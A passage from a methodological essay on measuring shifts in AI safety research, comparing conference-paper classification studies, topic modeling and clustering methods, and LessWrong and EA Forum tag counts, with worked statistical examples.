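| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | not covered |

Both studies show slow growth until 2023 and a sharp rise in 2024. They are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences. The studies also use nearly the same names for their classes and topics, and both used models from the DeepSeek family. If these models tend to classify any paper about chatbots as safety research, both studies would show the same false growth.

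The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. The Tracker reports a roughly 25-fold rise in share since 2019, but the 2019 figure is based on nine papers. Starting from 2020 gives a 12-fold rise.

The studies differ on which topic was largest in 2020. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's study, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 (19 of 34), while robustness, attacks, safeguards, alignment training and evaluations together made up 18%.

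Silva's scope rules explain much of this. They put robustness research on narrow vision models under reliability, and in 2020 most robustness research concerned image classifiers. They count interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it studies only toy models. The rules therefore exclude most early robustness papers and include many early interpretability papers. The Tracker also has a separate class for reliability and explainability, but its results suggest that it counted more of the early robustness work as safety and perhaps less of the interpretability work.

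The choice of which papers count as safety can change which topic is largest. Suppose a year has 20 papers on the robustness of image classifiers, 2 on the robustness of language models and 10 on interpretability. If all of them count as safety, robustness is the largest topic, with 22 of 32 papers (69%). Silva's rule excludes the 20 image-classifier papers, which makes interpretability the largest, with 10 of the remaining 12 (83%).

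The same rule inflates the measured growth of safety research as a whole, because robustness papers began to count as safety papers when researchers switched from image classifiers to language models. The published totals don't show how large this effect is.

The totals for all years reveal a further difference.

| Topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
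| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |

Adversarial robustness makes up twice as large a share of safety papers in the Tracker as in Silva's study, while red-teaming makes up a smaller share. Together, they account for 25% of safety papers in each study. A paper that attacks a language model and then proposes a defense could reasonably be counted under either topic, so anyone comparing the studies should merge the two topics.

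### Did agent foundations research decline?

In Silva's data, the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same between 2020 and 2025 while the rest of the field grew. There were 6 among the 34 safety papers in 2020, about 23 over the next four years (just under six a year), and about 8 among the 1,282 in 2025. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva describes it as having almost disappeared. To keep its 2020 share, agent foundations would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

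Three measures give three different answers.

| Question | Measure | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do researchers still publish on it? | Papers | 6 | about 8 |
| How large is it within the corpus? | Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| How large is it within safety research? | Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |

The number of papers on a topic is the right measure for a claim that researchers have abandoned it, and these counts don't support that claim. A topic's share of safety papers is the right measure of priorities, or of what a newcomer is likely to meet. By that measure, agent foundations has become marginal at these conferences. A topic's share of all accepted papers shows whether it has kept pace with the conferences' growth.

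A topic's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers on it grows rapidly. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while the number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417.

The number of papers on a topic can rise simply because the wider literature is growing. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early attempt to measure the field. They tuned keyword searches on Scopus, a database of published research, until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, and counted papers on 11 topics up to 2019. They found strong growth from 2015, led by interpretability. But they didn't divide these counts by the size of the wider literature, which was also growing, and they acknowledged that an increase in publishing outlets could have biased the results. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many relevant papers the searches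 missed.

The early agent foundations share is uncertain because there were so few safety papers. The Wilson interval is a suitable margin of error for small counts:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 6 of 34 papers, *p* = 0.176 and the interval runs from about 8% to 34%. With 8 of 1,282, it runs from 0.3% to 1.2%. The two intervals are far apart, so the fall in share is much larger than chance would explain. The exact size of the fall is not known with any precision, and Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

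Because the corpus contains every accepted paper rather than a sample, these intervals show how much a share could vary by luck from one year to the next if the underlying level of activity stayed the same. The halving in the share of all accepted papers could be luck of this kind, since a split at least as favorable to 2020 would occur about 12% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

The intervals also leave out classification mistakes. Moving two agent foundations papers to other safety topics would lower the share by six percentage points in 2020 but by less than 0.2 in 2025. The share also depends on how safety is defined. If a broader definition added 100 papers to the 2020 total and none to agent foundations, that year's share would be 6 of 134, or 4.5%. The 2025 share would still be lower, but the fall would be much smaller.

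### Topics that conferences miss

Some active areas hardly appear in conference programs. Of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers, nine concern control (safeguards against a deliberately misaligned model) and five concern model organisms (models trained to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study it). Silva found two papers on control and three on model organisms.

These figures are too low to use as estimates of how much work people do on either topic. Researchers often publish safety work as preprints, reports or posts that never go to a conference. Both studies also give each paper one main topic, so a control paper could be counted under monitoring or red-teaming. A corpus with nine control papers can't show whether control research is growing. A study of such topics needs to include preprints or forum posts, or at least every paper that mentions the topics.

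Excluding conference tracks can also hide work. Silva excluded tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where authors can publish new safety tests. If researchers move from the main track to one of these, their topic will seem to shrink.

### Incomplete years and changing conferences

The Tracker's 2026 figures cover ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The 2026 total of 11,979 accepted papers is therefore not directly comparable with the 2025 total of 12,249, which includes all three conferences. By Silva's count, ICLR and ICML together accepted 7,033 papers in 2025, so their combined total grew by about 70%. The share of safety papers is more reliable to compare than the number, because it is similar at all three conferences in the Tracker's data, but the best comparison uses the same conferences in both years. Roytburg and Miller's data are also incomplete, because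 they lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

Even in complete years, a change in the mix of conferences can change the overall share of safety papers. Suppose safety papers make up 2% of one conference and 10% of another every year. If the first has 900 papers and the second has 100, the overall share is 2.8%. If both later have 500, it rises to 6%, although the share at each conference is the same. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each conference separately, or by averaging the shares using the same weights every year.

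### AI-assisted papers and arXiv's new limit

Preprint counts have become harder to interpret because AI tools make papers easier to produce. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. A topic whose monthly count has doubled since 2024 may therefore have attracted no additional researchers.

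Dividing by all submissions only partly corrects for growth, because some sections grow faster than others. The Insider (2026) reported that arXiv's artificial intelligence section had grown more than sixfold in two years, while the other sections had doubled. Suppose papers on a topic in that section quadrupled in those two years. The topic's share of all arXiv submissions would have roughly doubled, but its share of the AI section would have fallen by more than a third. A study should choose its denominator, usually the relevant section, before looking at the result. It can also count distinct authors, whose number can't grow as fast as the number of papers.

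On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. According to The Insider, rejected papers also count toward the limit.

The submission limit can change a topic's share of papers even if research stays the same. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers submitted each month are on one topic, and five people submit eight of those 100 each. The limit cuts their combined total from 40 papers to 10, so the topic drops to 70. If nobody working on other topics exceeds the limit, the topic's share falls from 10% to 7.2% (70 of 970).

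arXiv's public records name each paper's submitter, so researchers can apply the limit of two papers per submitter per month to papers from before October 2026 as well. This makes the two periods more comparable, but it can't account for teams that now take turns submitting. Researchers should also mark October 2026 as a break in any chart and avoid fitting a single trend across it.

Other rules create smaller breaks in the counts. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors whose submissions show clear signs of unchecked AI-generated text (Maruccia, 2026). An earlier change, covered by The Decoder, requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them. Many research agendas are reviews or position papers, so a fall in the number of new agendas on arXiv could mean only that their authors now have to publish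 them elsewhere first.

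## Letting an algorithm find the topics

Fixed categories, such as Silva's 19 areas of safety research, miss any topic outside them. An algorithm can instead group texts that use similar language. Nobody has to list the topics in advance, so the results may include one that no researcher would have thought of. But researchers still choose the algorithm's settings, and some of these choices can make a shift appear where there was none or hide a real one.

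### Topic models

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), uses only word counts and ignores word order. If *θₖ* is the share of a document that belongs to topic *k*, and *φₖ(w)* is the probability of word *w* in that topic, the expected frequency of the word in the document is

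*P*(*w*) = Σ *θₖφₖ*(*w*)

Suppose a paper is 70% about reward learning and 30% about language models. If "reward" makes up 5% of the words in the first topic and 1% in the second, it should make up 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8% of the paper.

Nobody knows the mixtures or the topics in advance. Researchers choose the number of topics, and the algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the word counts. The researchers then name each topic after reading its most characteristic words. A topic's share in a given year is its average share across that year's documents.

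In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) used a variant of LDA to find topics in 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. In this variant, a paper's expected mix of topics can depend on its year and on whether it appeared in a journal or at a conference. They chose 150 topics and grouped them by how their yearly shares changed over time, which gave 45 rising topics, 71 roughly stable ones and 34 declining ones. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images, rose quickly from about 2012, while image processing stayed stable. Multilayer perceptrons, an early type of neural network, were the largest topic in the early 1990s but then declined.

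A topic can decline without researchers abandoning it. Zhou and colleagues describe the multilayer perceptron as a forerunner of modern deep networks, so it may have declined partly because researchers moved on to newer versions of the same idea. The number of papers published each year in this corpus also grew at least eightfold, so even a topic whose share fell by three-quarters would have at least twice as many papers a year as before.

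### Embedding and clustering

The second method represents each document by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced a widely used version with four steps:

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each document into a list of numbers. *Intelligent Scientific Literature Explorer using Machine Learning (ISLE)* (2025) uses a recent model from the Qwen3 family, which produces 1,024 numbers per document.
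2. **Reduce dimensions.** With so many numbers, the nearest and farthest documents can be almost equally far away. An algorithm called UMAP compresses the list while trying to keep neighbors together. In *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025), it goes from 1,024 numbers to five.
3. **Cluster.** Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of documents and leaves isolated ones unassigned, as outliers.
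4. **Label.** The software finds words that are unusually common in each cluster.

The labeling step gives each word in a cluster the weight *t* × log(1 + *A*/*f*), where *t* is the word's count in that cluster, *f* is its count across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose *A* is 10,000 and the logarithm is natural. If "reward" occurs 200 times in a cluster and 250 times overall, its weight is 743. If "model" occurs 300 times in the cluster but 6,000 times overall, its weight is 294, so "reward" describes the cluster better.

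Embeddings take context into account, which LDA does not. However, this kind of clustering puts each document in a single topic. A topic model could split a paper about reward hacking in language models evenly between those two subjects, but here it has to go in one of them.

The outliers can also distort a trend. A new topic with few papers may stay among the outliers for years, then seem to appear suddenly once it has enough papers to form a dense group. Researchers should therefore report the share of outliers in each period.

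### A 2022 map of alignment research

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues used embeddings to map the field shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They analyzed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 arXiv papers. SPECTER, a model designed for scientific papers, turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers. For forum posts, which often have no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs.

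Kirchner and colleagues then grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. It places that many centers among the documents, assigns each document to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The team chose five clusters after plotting how closely different numbers of clusters fitted the data.

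| Label | What it covers | Name in the appendix | Documents | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 567 | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Agent foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Language modeling | 593 | arXiv |
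| AI governance | How humanity can manage the transition to advanced AI | AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and keeping systems from acting against them | Value learning | 670 | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference. They charted each cluster's share by year but did not give the numbers. They call alignment foundations the historical origin of the field, which suggests that it made up a larger share of the early literature than of later work. The study is therefore evidence of the direction of change, but not of its size.

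The clusters also can't show whether researchers changed the problems they study. Agent alignment and tool alignment differ mainly in the type of system studied, so papers on reward hacking in games and in language models would probably fall into different clusters. If researchers moved from one system to the other, the map would show a change of topic even if they kept studying the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues warn that documents in the same cluster do not necessarily share a method or a research agenda.

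### The arXiv papers that seemed to disappear

In the original data, the number of alignment papers on arXiv fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection was missing recent papers, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand.

To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on the embeddings. It learned to separate the alignment papers they already had from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. On papers held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.75, which means it scores a random alignment paper above a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, which is a much easier test.

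They then applied the classifier to arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above 75%. Adding these 4,621 papers turned the decline into growth as rapid as the forum's.

The original decline was therefore an artifact, but the corrected growth is uncertain. The added papers outnumber the original ones by more than six to one, and Kirchner and colleagues give no error rate for them. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fixed percentage of ordinary AI papers, its count will rise whenever the section grows, even if alignment research does not. Human readers could estimate this error by checking a random sample of the accepted papers from each year.

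The gap could also have distorted the cluster shares, which appear to come from the original data. Papers in the tool alignment cluster, which covers language models, were published mostly on arXiv. Suppose a recent year had 300 forum posts and 200 arXiv papers, 100 of them about language models. The true share would be 100 of 500, or 20%. If the collection contained only a quarter of the arXiv papers, the measured share would be 25 of 350, or 7%. Missing papers could have hidden part of the shift that later researchers want to measure.

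Kirchner and colleagues checked that the five original clusters still occupied distinct regions when they redrew the map with the new papers. They do not report rerunning the clustering, so the new papers might form a sixth cluster that this check would miss.

### Choosing the number of topics

As with problem lists, the level of detail affects how large a shift appears. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents from each of two periods.

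| Subject | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 40 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 50 | 20 |
| Language models | 10 | 60 |

With three clusters, 50% of the documents have moved to a different topic. If the algorithm makes only two clusters and puts both kinds of system together, the figure is 20%. Splitting clusters into smaller ones can increase the measured shift but never reduce it.

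Very small clusters also reflect chance differences. Researchers can estimate these by splitting the documents from one period into two random halves and using the apparent shift between them as a baseline.

Grouping the same texts into different numbers of clusters lets readers see how much the result depends on the number chosen. Brooks grouped posts from 2024 and 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters. Brooks did not find the clusters very interesting on their own, but used them to compare cause areas. The project did not make the smaller clusters by subdividing the larger ones, so the 12 clusters do not necessarily fit inside the five. A topic could have its own cluster in one grouping and be spread across several clusters in the next.

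Zhou and colleagues tried seven topic counts between 50 and 500. They wanted each topic's main words to tend to occur together and to be rare in other topics, and they chose 150 to balance these two goals. Their main results also held with 100 and 200 topics.

### Fitting all years together or separately

Grootendorst fits the clusters once, on documents from all years, and then recalculates each topic's typical words for each period. A topic about cars might have "car" and "vehicle" as its main words overall, but "Tesla" in 2020. Because the clusters stay the same, each topic's share can be compared across periods. An optional setting averages each period's word weights with those of the period before. This makes the vocabulary seem to change more gradually than it did, so researchers looking for abrupt changes should turn it off.

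If one period has far more documents than another, it will largely determine the topics. In Silva's data, a model fitted to the safety papers from 2020 and 2025 would form nearly all its topics from the 1,282 later papers and assign the 34 earlier ones to the closest of those topics. The early field would then look like a small version of the recent one. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the model to equal random samples from each period and then assigning the remaining documents to the resulting topics. With only 34 papers from 2020, they would first have to combine several early years.

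Fitting a separate topic model to each period lets the topics suit that period's documents, but someone then has to match the topics across periods in a crosswalk. Some topics will have no match simply because the algorithm divided the material differently. Fitting separate models to two random halves of the same period shows how often this happens.

### Labels and changing words

Someone has to name the topics the algorithm finds, and the names affect how readers interpret a trend. A cluster's growth sounds like a change in technology if the cluster is named "language modeling", but like a change in the problem if it is named "tool alignment". Kirchner and colleagues used one set of names in their main text and another in the appendix. They chose the names partly by looking at which researchers published most in each cluster, then checked them against common words. It is safer to have two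 people name each topic from a random sample of its documents, without seeing the authors or dates.

Deciding which labels to combine can matter even more. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences between 2017 and 2025. In 2025, 1,296 papers had the exact label "large language models", but 3,720 had keywords containing the phrase "language model". The paper reports that the ratio of recent to early papers for "large language models" was about 300, and concludes that language models surged abruptly while reinforcement learning grew smoothly.

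That ratio is so high partly because the label was new. A count using the broader phrase gives fewer than 340 papers a year through 2022. The later rise to 3,720 is still steep, but the subject was already established.

Words can also change meaning. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin's 2023 index, reports that its compilers had to "half-abandon" the term "AI safety" because of "motivated semantic creep". It also predicts that people will misuse "alignment" because the word is confusing and attracts money. A topic model that uses only word counts could group papers that use a term in its new sense with the research it used to describe. Embeddings help because they use context, but an older embedding model may handle recent terms badly. Researchers can remove a suspect word from every document and rerun the analysis. If the trend disappears, it probably depended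 on that word.

### Testing the topics

The first test is to rerun the algorithm with different random starting points, or seeds, and different numbers of clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two runs agree. It looks at every pair of documents and checks whether both runs put the pair in the same cluster:

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

Here *S* is the number of pairs grouped together in both runs, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average number of pairs grouped together per run. Identical runs score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

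Suppose two runs each divide 100 documents into two clusters of 50, and 80 documents stay in the matching cluster. Then *S* = 1,650, *E* = 1,213 and *M* = 2,450, so the index is 0.35. The agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests, because random clusters would match for about half the documents.

The finding should also hold across the reruns. Running ten seeds with each of four choices for the number of clusters gives 40 results. If a topic's share falls in 38 of them, the decline doesn't depend much on these settings, but if it falls in only 22, the study hasn't found a decline.

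Stable clusters may not correspond to research topics. An algorithm could reliably separate forum posts from papers because of their format, and Kirchner and colleagues found that the two tend to occupy different parts of the map. Zhou and colleagues tested whether their topics reflected known subfields. As expected, the average similarity between papers was higher within a subfield, such as computer vision, than between subfields, but the difference was small (about 0.23 versus 0.14).

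Readers can test whether a cluster makes sense by trying to find the document that doesn't belong. Each reader sees four documents from one cluster and one from another, in random order. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If readers succeed in 35 of 50 trials, their success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 81%. Researchers should run the test separately for each period, since a topic that is coherent in recent papers may not be in older ones.

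Automatic coherence scores take less work, but Grootendorst calls them only an indication of quality and notes that they may not match human judgment for newer, embedding-based models.

The most important test for a study of research problems is to compare the clusters with hand coding. Suppose coders identify 100 papers on reward hacking, and the algorithm puts 45 in a reinforcement learning cluster, 50 in a language model cluster and 5 elsewhere. Neither of the two main clusters measures interest in reward hacking, even if both are stable and easy to recognize. The hand-made categories in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could be used for a similar check, although many of them describe methods.

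Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used BERTopic only to help draft the categories for their hand coding, because they considered its results too general for comparing individual risks.

### Are safety papers moving closer to ethics papers?

Embeddings can also measure whether two fields are becoming more alike, without any clusters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh embedded the titles and abstracts of their safety and ethics papers and calculated the cosine similarity of each safety paper to each ethics paper from the same year. For embeddings *a* and *b*, this is

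cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Its yearly average has risen over time.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared each year's safety papers with the average of all the ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average of all the safety papers, to see which field was moving toward the other. Only the safety papers became more similar to the other field's average. They take this as a sign that the fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may recently have made scientific prose more alike.

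A control group of papers from an unrelated field, such as quantum physics, would help test this explanation. If safety papers have moved just as much toward the control papers, a common writing style is the more likely cause. Any increase in similarity before late 2022 would also be hard to attribute to chatbots.

A shared subject could raise the similarity too. A safety paper on jailbreaks and an ethics paper on racial bias may have similar embeddings because both are about language models, even though they address different problems. Researchers could compare only papers about the same type of system, then check by hand whether the closest pairs address the same problem or only use the same words.

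## Counting forum posts by tag

Topic models and clustering infer a document's subject from its wording. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, people have already tagged most posts with subjects such as "Interpretability" or "AI safety", so a study can count the tags instead. These forums matter because much alignment work appears there first or only there. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, processed all Alignment Forum posts as well as the alignment papers on arXiv.

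Some topics look much smaller in a count of conference papers than in a count of forum posts. The table compares the number of conference papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker with the post totals that LessWrong showed beside its tags in 2026.

| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | LessWrong posts, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 1,493 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 345 |
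| Control | 9 | 771 |

The conferences have 73 interpretability papers for every control paper, while LessWrong has about two interpretability posts for every control post. The two counts cover different years and use different rules for inclusion, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

### How posts get their tags

Any LessWrong user can create a tag, apply it to any post and vote on how relevant it is. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, a post has a tag if the votes add up to a positive score. Votes count for more if the voter has more karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts and comments. Staff review new tags and can overrule the votes. The FAQ also says users needn't tag weak posts or posts that barely touch on a topic, so a count of tagged posts can miss some posts on the topic.

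When the EA Forum introduced tags in June 2020, only moderators could create them. Gertler (2020) explained in *Forum update* that this was to avoid having separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk". Now anyone can propose a tag, but EA Forum staff vet it, and the proposer has to find at least three existing posts by different authors in which the topic is a central theme. The standard for applying an existing tag is lower. Draft guidance from the EA Forum suggests that the topic should be the main focus of at least one paragraph or five sentences, and comments count too, so a post can get a tag because of what its readers discussed.

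Language models also apply some tags. LessWrong had begun using one by January 2023, according to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*. The site also has broad "core tags", such as AI and Rationality, and moderators make sure almost every post has at least one. On the EA Forum, a language model makes most decisions about the "Community" tag, which is for posts about the effective altruism movement itself. A staff member disclosed this in a reply to Kulveit in *Jan Kulveit's quick takes*, and thought the system made too many mistakes.

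Both sites introduced tagging in 2020 (LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page dates the FAQ to July of that year), so every tag on a post from 2016–2019 was added retroactively. Both sites encouraged users to tag old posts. *PSA* (2020) asked LessWrong users to search for relevant posts whenever they created a tag, and *The EA Forum Editing Festival has begun* announced a drive to tag as many posts as possible. Coverage is still uneven, and *Please tag your posts* reports that many highly relevant EA Forum posts have no tag.

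### Preparing the data

Researchers should download every post with its date, authors, tags, length and karma, and record the day of the download, because tags can change and deleted posts disappear. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of the EA Forum in 2023, uses data downloaded on May 6, 2024, so it leaves out anything users had deleted by then. Researchers should also check the posts' dates, since the same author had earlier found a post dated 1972.

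The next step is to merge tags that mean the same thing. Gertler wanted to avoid having separate tags for AI Risk, AI Safety and AI Alignment, but LessWrong has all three, with 1,572, 99 and 8 posts respectively. It also has the tags "Information theory", with 91 posts, and "Information Theory", with 159. A merged tag should count each post once, so these two cover between 159 and 250 posts, depending on how many posts have both.

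Related tags make counting harder. LessWrong has 345 posts under Agent Foundations and 590 under Decision Theory, which many agent foundations researchers study. If a study counts decision theory as part of agent foundations, the total is between 590 and 935, depending on how many posts have both tags. The EA Forum's guidance is to add a broader tag only if it is relevant in its own right, so a broad tag may not include all the posts under its narrower ones. Researchers should write down which tags belong to each topic before they count.

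Researchers also have to remove crossposts, which are copies of the same text on more than one site. All Alignment Forum posts are also LessWrong posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), so adding the two sites' totals would count them twice. Authors also crosspost between LessWrong and the EA Forum. Researchers can match titles and keep the earliest date, as with papers that appear both on arXiv and at a conference, but they should also combine the tags from both sites.

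Daily counts are noisy, so it helps to report shares over a moving window, such as the previous 21 days in *EA EDA*. Pooling the posts in the window is better than averaging the daily shares. If a topic has 1 of 2 posts one day and 2 of 20 the next, its daily shares average 30%, but it has only 3 of the 22 posts (14%). A window that looks backward shows changes late, and with a 21-day window, a sudden jump takes three weeks to appear in full. Small topics need a window of several months or a year.

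### Whole and fractional counting

Most posts have several tags. Whole counting gives a post's full weight to each of its tags, while fractional counting divides the weight equally among them. For *N* posts, the two shares of topic *k* are

whole share = (1/*N*) Σ *xᵢₖ*

fractional share = (1/*N*) Σ *xᵢₖ*/*tᵢ*

where *xᵢₖ* is 1 if post *i* has tag *k* and 0 otherwise, and *tᵢ* is the number of tags on the post.

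Suppose 100 posts carry 160 tags. Fifty posts have one tag, 40 have two and 10 have three.

| Topic | Only tag | One of two | One of three | Whole share | Fractional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 40 | 10 | 58% | 31.3% |
| Language models | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 23.3% |
| Governance | 22 | 0 | 10 | 32% | 25.3% |
| Agent foundations | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20.0% |

For governance, the fractional share is (22 + 10/3)/100 = 25.3%. Language models have a much larger share than governance under whole counting but a slightly smaller one under fractional counting, because no post is tagged with language models alone. The whole-count shares add up to 160%, so they can't be used in a pie chart or to calculate a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which both need shares that add up to 100%.

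Whole counting measures how many posts discuss a topic, while fractional counting measures how posts divide among topics. Both are sensitive to tagging habits. On the EA Forum, the average number of tags per post rose from 1.6 in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023. That increase would make the average topic's share under whole counting about 2.4 times as large even if people wrote about the same things. Extra tags have the opposite effect under fractional counting. If a post tagged only "agent foundations" gains two more tags, its contribution to that topic falls from 1 to 1/3. Using a fixed set of topic tags and ignoring the rest reduces both effects.

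### What the existing counts found

In 2021, no core tag covered more than 30% of LessWrong posts. AI posts then surged from April 2022, while the monthly number of posts under most other core tags stayed about the same. Those topics lost share because the added AI posts raised the total. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* links the surge to two widely read pessimistic posts about AI risk, the release of Google's language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, and new training programs for alignment researchers.

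The surge began more than seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so the choice of cut-off date matters here too. But the AI tag covers everything from forecasts to government policy, so this count can't show whether the problems studied within alignment changed.

*EA EDA* found that AI safety became the most common topic on the EA Forum in March 2023 and remained so for the rest of the year. It used a whole count, the share of posts with each tag. Animal welfare also rose from about 7.9% to 13.9% of posts, and global health and development rose from 9.9% to 14.7%.

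In the same author's previous analysis, which covered September 2014 to June 2023, AI posts started to climb in the second half of 2021. "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and then gave way to "AI safety". Someone who didn't merge the two would mistakenly report a collapse in one topic and a surge in another.

An earlier count grouped the EA Forum's tags into cause areas and found little change in the mix of posts over the years. AI, animal welfare and catastrophic risks each had roughly the same number of posts, and global development had about half as many. Commenters raised two objections that apply to most tag counts. First, most AI posts go to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so counting only EA Forum posts could miss a rise in interest. Second, the categories were somewhat arbitrary. The count put nuclear and biological risks under catastrophic rather than long-term risks, and moving them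 would have made the long-term category much larger.

The two longer EA Forum counts differ on global development. One shows its share rising slowly since 2014, and the other shows it falling in the early years and changing little since 2016. Growth in tags per post could explain some of this, because it raises the share of posts with any given tag.

Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of posts with particular alignment tags, such as Interpretability or Agent Foundations, for 2025 or 2026. The LessWrong totals cover all years, so they can't show a trend. Subtracting the totals in an older copy of the tag list from those in a newer one gives the number of posts that gained a tag in between, but some of those posts may have been published much earlier. To find out whether agent foundations posts have declined, researchers would have to download the posts and sort them by publication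 date.

### Tags that arrive late

A topic can look new because its tag is new. In December 2022, a LessWrong editor added 26 tags to the site's main list of concepts, including Agent Foundations, Deceptive Alignment and RLHF (training a model on human ratings of its answers), and noted that the past year had brought many important new tags. Agent foundations research began well before that year, so a tag count includes its early posts only if users went back and labeled them.

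LessWrong shows when a user applied a tag to a post, which lets researchers see how much of the labeling was retroactive. They can't tell from a missing tag whether someone rejected it or nobody considered it, so they also have to read a random sample of untagged posts from each period.

Suppose an early year and a late year each have 1,000 posts, with 20 tagged as agent foundations in the early year and 50 in the late one. Coders read 200 of the 980 untagged early posts and find 6 on the topic. That suggests that about 29 early posts lack the tag and that the true early share is 4.9% rather than 2%. If coders find none in a similar sample from the late year, most of the apparent growth was due to tagging. The 95% interval for the early share is wide, at roughly 3% to 8%.

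Tags can also gain unrelated posts, because people apply them without reading the description. LessWrong's FAQ calls this "drift". "AI Control" is likely to drift, since "control" has an everyday meaning as well as the technical one. Coders should therefore read a sample of tagged posts too. Relevance scores can help with borderline cases. An answer in *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have* recommends applying tags liberally and letting votes sort out the weaker matches, so researchers can repeat the count using only posts that score high for the tag.

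### Changes in site rules

The EA Forum moved Community posts out of its main list in February 2023, as Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023) explained in *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*. AI safety became the top tag the next month. *EA EDA* attributes this mostly to the release of GPT-4 and an open letter about AI risk, but the decline in Community posts would have raised AI safety's share anyway. The shares of animal welfare and global health rose at the same time, which also fits a decline in Community posts. Charting post counts alongside the shares would help to separate the two causes.

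A rule can also make authors post elsewhere. Kulveit moved a post about the concept of charity to LessWrong after the EA Forum labeled it Community. Arepo (2025) showed in *The 'community' tag is problematic* that it is hard to predict which posts get the tag, by asking readers to guess which of 18 posts had it. A commenter pointed out that an article saying the AI safety training pipeline had too many researchers was labeled Community, while a post calling for more such training was not. Researchers should avoid using this tag to exclude posts unless someone has recoded a sample.

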